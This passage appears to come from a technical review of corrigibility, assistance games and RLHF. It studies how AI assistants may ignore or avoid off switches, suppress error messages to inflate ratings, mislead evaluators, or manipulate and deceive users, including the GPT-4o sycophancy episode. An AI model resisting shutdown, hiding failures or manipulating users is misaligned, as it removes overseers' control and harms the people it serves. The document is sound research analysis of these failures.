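The table also shows how a single assistant's choice changes as it learns. Suppose the piano's owner errs 10% of the time. At a probability of 0.6, waiting is worth 4.92 and selling 1.2, so the assistant asks her. It then reads her old letters, and the probability rises to 0.95. Waiting is now worth 8.49 and selling 8.9, so it sells the piano without asking.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that this makes uncertainty a poor basis for control, and Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the objection in detail. Its example is an AI that gives equal probability to three reward functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$. The AI starts to pursue $U_1$ and sees its programmers approaching the off switch. It infers that $U_1$ is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. If the programmers know which of those two is right and can pursue it fairly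 well, shutting down may be the AI's best choice, even if they are less capable than the AI.

An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose shutting down would score 6 by the right function, while the AI could find a compromise that scores 5 by either function. If these were its only options, it should shut down. But it could also avoid the switch, keep watching the programmers until it works out which function is right, and then score 10 by that function. If a wrong guess scores 0, the AI has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects a more than 60% chance of identifying the right function later.

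Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap. In their game, the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about $U$. They noted that an assistant with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

Making the AI believe that it can't learn any more would not close the gap, as Arbital explains. The AI defers because it believes that what people do depends on which function is right, so it can learn by watching them. If it expected to learn nothing more from observation, it would have no reason to defer, and would maximise the average of the remaining functions as if that average were a fixed goal.

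In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same decline in a game with many rounds. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The paper proves that the optimal robot never earns less on average than one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions, a robot that estimated the human's preferences from her orders became less obedient as it learned, until it obeyed only the orders that were right. When the human was more erratic, the robot took longer to learn what she wanted but eventually gained more by disobeying her.

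### When the assistant is sure and wrong

One reply is that the assistant should act once it knows what the owner wants. An owner who has wanted to sell her piano for years gains little from being asked, and she might answer wrongly. In a comment on a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman, Adam Gleave allowed that losing deference may be fine if the AI has learned a person's preferences perfectly. But he pointed out that a wrong model undermines this reply. If the AI is wrongly convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may treat her request for chocolate as a failure to admit her real tastes.

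The piano example shows the difference between being confident and having ruled out the truth. Suppose the assistant sees the owner press the switch but can still choose whether to obey. She errs 10% of the time, independently on each press, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.95 that she wants to sell. After one press, this falls to 0.68, but selling still has an expected value of about 2.9, so the assistant ignores her. After a second press, the probability falls to 0.19 and the assistant stops.

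If the designer never considered that anyone might be attached to a piano, and so the prior gives a probability of 1 to a sale being worth +10, the assistant will treat every press of the switch as a mistake, however many times the owner presses it.

An assistant that is certain of its plan won't defer just because it is uncertain about something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI built to optimise human preferences, which announces that it will cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. Asking people would help it choose the colour, but nothing they said would make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

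Arbital describes the general problem using $T$, the goal the AI would have after seeing all the evidence it could get, and $V$, what people actually value. If $T$ matched $V$, there would be little need for an off switch. If $T$ is far from $V$, an AI that can foresee where its learning will end has the same reasons to resist people as one that had $T$ as its goal from the start. It also has a reason to stop people from correcting its prior.

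This argument shows that uncertainty alone isn't enough to keep an assistant under control. It applies only if the assistant can foresee the result of its learning and avoid the switch in the meantime, and if a large enough disagreement remains at the end. In the comments on Freedman and Gleave's post, one reader argued that human irrationality does little harm if the assistant knows exactly how the human is irrational, and that the harm comes from a wrong model of the human or a prior that excludes what she values. Another reader listed standard statistical remedies, such as including many different models.

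Milli and colleagues' results support giving a robot a model of the human's preferences with too many features rather than too few. A robot whose model left out something the human cares about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. With irrelevant features in its model, the robot was more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed.

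They also point out that if the robot refuses her first order, its model probably lacks a feature. This test applies to a robot that estimates her preferences by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the θ that makes her orders most probable and ignoring the prior. Such a robot follows her first order if any θ in its model would make that order the best one. For example, a robot that rates sofas only by comfort and size would refuse an order for one sofa if another was better on both counts. Someone who orders it anyway may be looking at the price.

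### An assistant with a sign error

In Milli and colleagues' game, the robot has the correct reward function apart from the unknown θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) allows for a programming mistake in the function itself, so the two players no longer have exactly the same payoffs.

In Carey's example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe option is worth 1, and a risky option is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an option. With probability 0.1, the system has a sign error and rates the risky option at $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky option whatever the human recommends.

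When θ is 1, she loses 50 from the mistake. This happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. Carey then adds an off switch, which the human can use after the system has taken the risky option but before the loss occurs.

| Design | What the faulty system does when θ is 1 | Best average for the human |
|---|---|---|
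| It decides for itself whether to obey the switch | ignores the switch | negative |
| Its code forces it to obey | shuts down | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the place where the switch works | avoids that place | negative |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, as the sound system also does | 0 |
| It gets as much for shutting down as for going on, and avoiding the switch has a small cost | shuts down | positive |
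| The same, but avoiding the switch brings a small benefit | avoids the switch | negative |

The faulty system ignores the ordinary switch because it calculates that carrying on is better than shutting down for every value of θ. The human's order to shut down is evidence about θ, but the mistake is in the reward function, which the system treats as certain. A switch that forces the system to obey works until the system can get around it. The system's model allows for people occasionally giving orders at random, so avoiding the switch is the only way to be sure of carrying on.

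The last two rows show a remedy called utility indifference, which compensates the system for shutting down so that it gains nothing by avoiding the switch. But the result then depends on any slight advantage or disadvantage of disabling the switch. Carey notes that a system might well find another use for the switch's parts, which would be enough reason to disable it.

Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey for a trial period, check how well its model predicted the human's orders, and keep obeying permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test but behave badly afterwards. It can't distinguish a particular good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same label. The human always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial it performs the bad action instead, so if the good action were shutting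 down, the robot would never shut down again.

The numbers are chosen to make the failure severe, so they don't show how often it would happen. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something in the design has gone wrong, but the proof of deference assumes that nothing has. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that handles shutdown even if the prior or the reward function is wrong, and a system that has no incentive to remove that module.

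### More rounds and costly questions

Even with a correct reward function and prior, deference depends on details of the game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds. (A corrigible system tolerates or helps with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down.) Suppose there are 100 rounds, action $a$ is worth −1 and action $b$ is worth 1. The assistant proposes $a$, and the human tells it to shut down. The assistant learns that $a$ is bad, but it knows nothing about $b$ and has 99 rounds left. Its best policy is to ignore the order, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose $b$ in the next.

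Part of the problem is that the human can only approve the action or shut the assistant down. Freedman and Gleave add a third option, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the game. A rational human who could say "wait" but orders a shutdown instead must think the assistant has nothing better to offer, so the assistant has no incentive to stay on.

In longer games, she is also more likely to misjudge what she is approving, because people misjudge plans with many steps more often than single actions. The assistant has less reason to defer to someone who makes more mistakes. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small steps. A commenter doubted that small steps are always easier to judge. If the assistant asked her to approve each bit it sends over the internet, she would understand each question but not know the consequences.

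Asking about every step also takes up her time. In the piano example, suppose she never errs but each question reduces the reward by $c$. Waiting is then worth $6 - c$ at the start, so the assistant asks if $c$ is below 4.8. Once its probability reaches 0.95, it asks only if $c$ is below 0.6. As Freedman and Gleave point out, a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, so an optimal one will often act without asking.

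They consider some of these failures less serious than others. In their examples, most assistants that disobey a shutdown order pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. This conclusion is reasonable for an assistant whose model is right, but the assistant with the sign error carries out the action the human was trying to stop.

### The File Deletion Game

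The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and show that an optimal assistant may then bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their File Deletion Game, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit only the old version or only the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

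| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, which is worth 0. If she has version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Each case occurs half the time, so waiting is worth 1 on average.

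If the optimal assistant has the old code, it runs that code at once, which is worth $(3 - 1)/2 = 1$. It doesn't wait for the human's decision because she would block the old code on the computer where it works and allow it on the one where it fails. If the assistant has written the new code, it waits. She then agrees if she has version 2.0 and refuses if she has 1.0, which is worth $5/2$. The overall average is $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{5}{2} = \frac{7}{4}$.

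Garber and colleagues prove that deference is optimal again if the assistant knows nothing relevant that she doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In this game, if the assistant told her which code it had written, she would run only the code that works, and the average would rise to $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$. But if *she* can tell the assistant everything she has observed, then in some optimal pair of policies the assistant never waits for her. This resembles fully updated deference, except that she has given the assistant the information herself.

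Giving her only some more information can have the opposite effect. In a second version of the game, her computer is equally likely to run 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Code A works on 1.0 and 2.0, and code B works on 1.1 and 2.0.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on either version that begins with 1 and agrees on 2.0. The assistant then does best by waiting with both codes, which is worth 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, she can also agree on 1.1, where code B is worth 3. But she can't see which code the assistant has written, so she would also agree to code A on 1.1, where it is worth −2. With code A, waiting is now worth $(0 - 2 + 3)/3 = \frac{1}{3}$ and acting at once is worth $(1 - 2 + 3)/3 = \frac{2}{3}$. The assistant therefore runs code A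 without asking and waits only with code B. The average rises to $\frac{4}{3}$, although the assistant now defers to her less often.

Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the assistant less information or let it send a larger but still limited set of messages. Some of the reversals persist even if the human draws no conclusions from being asked. Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations have this structure.

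Garber and colleagues argue that this may be a problem even though the optimal policies give her a higher payoff, because the payoffs in the game may not capture everything she cares about. If they don't, an assistant that avoids the switch to raise the payoff may be making her worse off.

The human may also decline to decide, like the supervisor in Tong's warehouse game. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and would step in only if it were above about 34%. Over repeated rounds, she can learn from accidents or from the robot's requests, which gives the robot a reason to ask. But she responds a round late, so the first request lowers the robot's payoff before it does any good.

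### Control and good outcomes

An assistant might shut down at all the right moments and still leave the human without control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the two. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- It is obedient, so it would shut down, along with any other systems it had created, whenever she asked.
- It ensures that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, she would be better off with one.
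- It is cautious, so shutting it down leaves her no worse off on average than a neutral baseline. This stops it from making itself indispensable.

They prove that such a system does her no harm on average. It can't use lies or threats to avoid a shutdown that she needs, because those would stop her from being vigilant. But it may manipulate her in other ways. For example, it could cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue because the overall result was good.

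A system is *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever the human would be better off if it did, whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot whose user may or may not want to keep talking. One policy leaves her alone and does as she asks. Another manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. Both policies are shutdown aligned because they shut down at the right times, but only the first leaves her in control. If her values changed so that she cared only about whether the chatbot obeyed her, the second policy would be worth −1, while shutting down would be worth 0.

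They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a guarantee that, however her values change, and her requests with them, the system will leave her at least as well off as a shutdown would, provided that the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

An optimal assistant in an assistance game aims at shutdown alignment. Carey and Everitt show that it succeeds if it knows the human's values and everything she has observed, it can reliably shut itself down, and she never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better. Control also requires the assistant to stay uncertain. If it can never rule out that she is right to ask for a shutdown, and can't be sure of acting well when she isn't vigilant, then a cautious assistant that doesn't always shut down can be shutdown aligned only by keeping her vigilant and obeying her.

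Carey and Everitt also propose making the three conditions explicit constraints, so that a system maximises its reward only among the policies that satisfy them. This guarantees control if at least one policy satisfies all three. But vigilance and caution are defined by what is actually good for her, and a designer able to calculate that could build a system to maximise it directly. They suggest approximations that need less knowledge of her values, such as penalising actions with large or irreversible effects and having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of her.

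## Language models trained on user feedback: a two-part design in use

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than by solving an assistance game. In RLHF, one model learns to predict people's judgements and another learns to write whatever the first one scores highly. This resembles the two-part design in the cake-or-death puzzle, where the agent rigs its own learning. Language models trained on feedback have misled or flattered people in experiments and in at least one commercial product, but it isn't obvious that rigging was the cause.

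### How RLHF works

The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text, and usually trains it further on examples of good answers. The rest of the process has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. The developer collects many such choices.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that accounts for the choices.
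3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Learning the scores requires a model of how raters choose, normally the Boltzmann model. At $\beta = 1$, if raters prefer one answer to another 73% of the time, the reward model should score the preferred answer 1 point higher. The rule treats every choice as evidence of what an answer is worth, even if the answer fooled the rater.

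Emmons and colleagues describe RLHF as an algorithm for solving assistance games. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats it as a special case of assistance in which the human's only actions are statements of preference. Both descriptions are compatible with calling RLHF a two-part design, because RLHF only approximates a solution to the game and omits the features that the argument against rigging relies on. A policy that solved the game would keep probabilities over θ, and would use the same model of the rater to predict her choices and to interpret them. RLHF replaces the probabilities with a single estimate of the reward and trains the language model to score highly on it. The language model may ask a clarifying question because raters like such questions, but not because the answer would reduce uncertainty about θ.

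How far the language model can influence its own reward depends on when the developer collects the feedback. Let $D(\pi)$ be the feedback that people give to policy $\pi$, and let $f$ be the rule that turns feedback into a reward function. With a frozen reward model, people rate an earlier policy $\pi_0$, and the reward function then stays fixed:

$$\hat{R} = f(D(\pi_0))$$

The policy being trained can find answers that the reward model overrates, but it can't change the reward model. This design is much like Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual repair with $\pi_0$ as the default policy. It prevents rigging, but the learned reward function may still be bad.

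With live feedback, the developer releases policy $\pi_k$, collects ratings from its users and trains the next policy on them:

$$\hat{R}_{k+1} = f(D(\pi_k))$$

The reward function now depends on how the policy treats its users, so the learning may be riggable.

### Failures that a rater can't see

Lang and colleagues studied raters who see only part of an agent's work. In one of their examples, an agent has installed some graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, which also appears in Emmons and colleagues' game. Trying adds 10 if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace there. A hidden failure subtracts a further 1 because the rater dislikes it.

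If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$, so she rates this log at the average, −2. She rates a visible failure at its true value of −4. Hiding a failure raises the agent's rating from −4 to −2 but lowers the true value from −4 to −5.

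The table gives the averages when CUDA installs successfully half the time. It also covers a case where CUDA installs 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a log with no message about CUDA hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% success) | Rated value (50% success) | True value (10% success) | Rated value (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
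| tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

RLHF selects the policy with the highest rated value. When CUDA is as likely to install as to fail, that policy hides errors unless the rater's suspicion is above 5/6. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. When CUDA will probably fail, the agent should stop, but a suspicious rater would take its silence for a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation with error messages on, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. They call this *overjustification*.

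They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The reason is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overrates a policy's outcomes, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underrates them. Then

$$\text{rated value} = \text{true value} + E^+ - E^-$$

If one policy has a higher rated value than another but a lower true value, it must have a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$. A higher $E^+$ means the policy inflates its results, and a lower $E^-$ means it gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

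One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can see and what she believes when she sees it. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater. The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of four tests, including the one with 10% success, though they attributed the result in that test to luck. In the fourth test, with even odds of success, it still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings determine only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns much more value to success with errors suppressed fits the ratings as well as the true one.

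The gap between rated and true value would disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic. The same assumption allowed the human in Emmons and colleagues' game to keep calibrated beliefs while an optimal assistant hid things for her benefit.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. It used two small, now old models, LLaMA-2-7B for reading comprehension and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The reading model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The programming model had to write a program that passed every test in a set averaging 34 tests.

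For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two frozen reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each reading answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

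| Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The reading models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of, even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

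The reading results are weaker evidence than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only the first few hundred tokens (pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When a model can't find the right answer and its score doesn't depend on finding it, the model can improve only by sounding convincing.

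Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using the newer Llama 3.1 and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, which the original paper doesn't mention.

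Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading behaviour. They are right about the reading task, where the behaviour came from a setup that made honest improvement almost impossible.

### Training on simulated users

Users rate answers to their own questions, often after telling the language model a lot about themselves, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and are unknown to the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what this difference makes possible.

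Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. They trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then started the next round with the updated model. They first assumed that harmful replies could win over every user.

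| Topic | Conversation length (steps) | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | encourage the drug use, violence or theft that tempted the user |
| Booking a trip | 2 | claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on a risky act | 2 | leave out the drawbacks, so that the user was more likely to try it |
| Politics | 1 | agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

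These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice. A policy that treated all users alike would have received lower ratings from one of the two groups.

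The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples had little effect on the therapy model, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead try to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather. The filter was less likely to catch this. Standard tests for sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with people) often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original.

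The experiment used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because its users always enjoyed the harmful act and gave higher ratings afterwards. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. That is plausible, but the simulated users reliably rewarded the bad behaviour, and real ratings would be sparser and noisier.

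### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It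 also wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

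OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without user ratings, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### Newer evidence from real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closer to such a comparison. The developers trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with "Love", then trained three versions of a language model that gave this prediction no, moderate or heavy weight. They assigned real users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The more weight the prediction had, the more Love reactions the model received. The version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. This failure was milder than those in the simulations, and the main effect was on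 the model's personality.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for more serious harm. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements or lead her to act against her values. For example, an assistant might write all of a user's romantic messages, which she then sends unchanged. The most common severe type, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

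In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It didn't reliably discourage the more harmful answers, and sometimes scored them higher. These findings show that the ratings could push training in a bad direction, but don't establish that this happened. Such conversations became more common among rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, since the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

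*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimising against a learned reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers. Raters' occasional liking for flattery is therefore not enough to cause the increase. Greater capability may not reduce sycophancy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the greater sycophancy of larger models to their skill at inferring what a user already believes.

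### Rigging or a faulty score

A policy can earn an undeserved score by finding answers that a fixed scoring rule overrates, or it can rig the score by changing the rule or the people behind it. In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater's interpretation of each log is fixed, so a policy that hides errors is exploiting a faulty score, not rigging it. Wen and colleagues' experiments used frozen rewards, so they also involve exploitation rather than rigging.

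The GPT-4o update also looks like the result of a faulty score. OpenAI trained the model before releasing it, so the model could have had little influence on the ratings it learned from. Its flattery did influence the decision to launch, because OpenAI relied on users' approval. If a company repeatedly trains on ratings and releases the versions that users like, its models could gradually change what users approve of, but OpenAI's accounts don't show that this happened.

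Williams and colleagues describe behaviour like that of their models as feedback tampering, Everitt and colleagues' term for influencing feedback to get an easier reward. "Faulty score" is more exact for most of the settings Williams and colleagues use, because each simulated user follows fixed instructions and remembers nothing from earlier rounds, so the model can't change how the next user rates it. In the therapy and political settings, the conversation also ends after one reply. The booking model's behaviour is deceptive inflation, because it deceives a user who can't see the failed attempt.

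In the advice setting, the model's first reply affects whether the user tries, say, smoking, and a user who has enjoyed it gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model has both changed its rater and received higher ratings for it, because her ratings are a poor measure of good advice.

Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is exploiting a rater's mistakes or changing the rater. As Armstrong's construction in the heroin discussion shows, an agent that rigs its learning acts exactly like one that maximises some fixed, strange reward. Wen and colleagues' comparison with training on actual correctness can't separate the two either, because a true reward removes both motives. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the learning process or the people who give the ratings.

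Researchers could train two copies of a model, one on live ratings and one on a reward model frozen beforehand. If only the copy trained on live ratings misbehaved, it might have changed its users, or it might have found weaknesses in them that the frozen reward model had missed. To tell which, researchers could show that copy's answers to similar people who had never used it. If these newcomers approved of the answers as much as its regular users did, the model would be exploiting weaknesses that people already had. If only the regular users approved, the model had probably changed them, provided that the two groups didn't differ from the start.

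A policy that accepts a lower rating now to get better ratings later would also be a sign of rigging, because a flaw in how people rate single replies couldn't explain it. The assistant that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist behaves this way, and it would leave him alone if it planned only one step ahead. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They blame the training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

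A test of this kind needs records of users' later behaviour as well as their immediate reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a system that predicts several user behaviours over several time periods, partly to detect when a model is exploiting its reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This should lower the score for flattery that users later regret, but it would also reward a model for changing what satisfies them.

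## A building assistant in Minecraft: does the guarantee survive approximate solutions?

A developer could train an assistant to play the assistance game itself instead of training it on people's ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in 2025 with an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Their method, AssistanceZero, solves the game approximately. A neural network estimates what the person wants, and the assistant plans with those estimates. The proof against rigging assumes exact Bayesian updating, so it may not hold for a network that updates wrongly or has learned to pursue something else.

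### Why exact solutions are out of reach

With a fixed human, an assistance game is a POMDP, and an exact solution must specify an action for every belief the assistant might reach. Laidlaw and colleagues cite results from 1987 and 2003 showing that such planning is intractable in general. For some versions of the problem, no algorithm can solve every case. A respondent in the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda* similarly argued that the inference becomes impractical as the environment gets bigger and runs for longer.

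Finding an optimal pair of policies is hard even if each player moves only once. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this with games in which the human's action only sends a signal. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons, the assistant then cooks one dish, and the person is equally likely to have any of six tastes. Soup suits tastes 1 to 4, salad suits 1, 2 and 5, and curry suits 3, 4 and 6. With two buttons, the assistant can use at most two dishes. If it starts with soup, which suits the most tastes, adding either of the others brings the total to only five. The best pair of policies uses salad and curry, which together suit all six.

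Trying every combination solves this small case. But with 10 tastes, 5 buttons and 10 dishes, there are $5^{10} \times 10^5$ pairs of policies, or almost a trillion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to find a pair that earns more than a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible reward, so almost certainly no fast method can do this in every case.

The hard part of these games is choosing the code. Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant can easily calculate its best reply to each button. In longer games, planning is hard even when the human's policy is fixed.

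### An algorithm that reaches 63%

In the same July 2026 paper, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give fast learning algorithms that achieve this fraction when the two players repeat a one-move game. They measure the shortfall after $T$ rounds as

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \max_{\pi^H,\, \pi^A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H, \pi^A) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^H_t, \pi^A_t)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, and the second is what the players earned. The shortfall grows no faster than roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, the bound improves to roughly $T^{1/2}$.

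The human's algorithm works out a good plan for both players, carries out her half, and rarely changes the plan. For each human action, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have earned the most reward, and it adapts when she changes her plan. It needs no model of the human and keeps no probabilities over θ, so it has no posterior to manipulate.

The guarantee requires the assistant to see the true reward after every round, which the basic game hides from it. If the reward came from the human's rating instead, the assistant would again gain by winning undeserved approval, as in RLHF. The guarantee also requires the human to follow the algorithm prescribed for her, which few people would do.

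It fails if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two signals, and the players earn 1 whenever the assistant guesses the preference. In hindsight, the best code ignores the rarest preference and is right at least two thirds of the time. But an adversary who knows how the players choose can always find a preference they will get right at most half the time. For example, if the assistant usually reads one signal as the first preference and the other as the second, it will usually miss the third. The players therefore earn at least 1/6 less per round than the best code would, however long they play. With five preferences and four signals, the same argument rules out even the 63% guarantee.

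This is a worst case, in which preferences change specifically to defeat the players, so it doesn't show that an assistant would fail with someone whose tastes merely drift as she uses it.

### When one move is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, also writing in July 2026, look for games that a robot can solve exactly and quickly. In their example of building an L or another shape from blocks, the robot interprets a person's move by assuming she anticipated how a simple robot would respond. That simple robot assumes she is building alone.

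Take a prior of 0.3 for the alternative shape. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1, counting the person's block and the robot's next one. The imagined person expects a robot that makes some random mistakes, with $\beta = 1$. Her two moves then have these values:

| What she wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative | 0.92 | −0.24 |
| The L | 1.08 | 1.76 |

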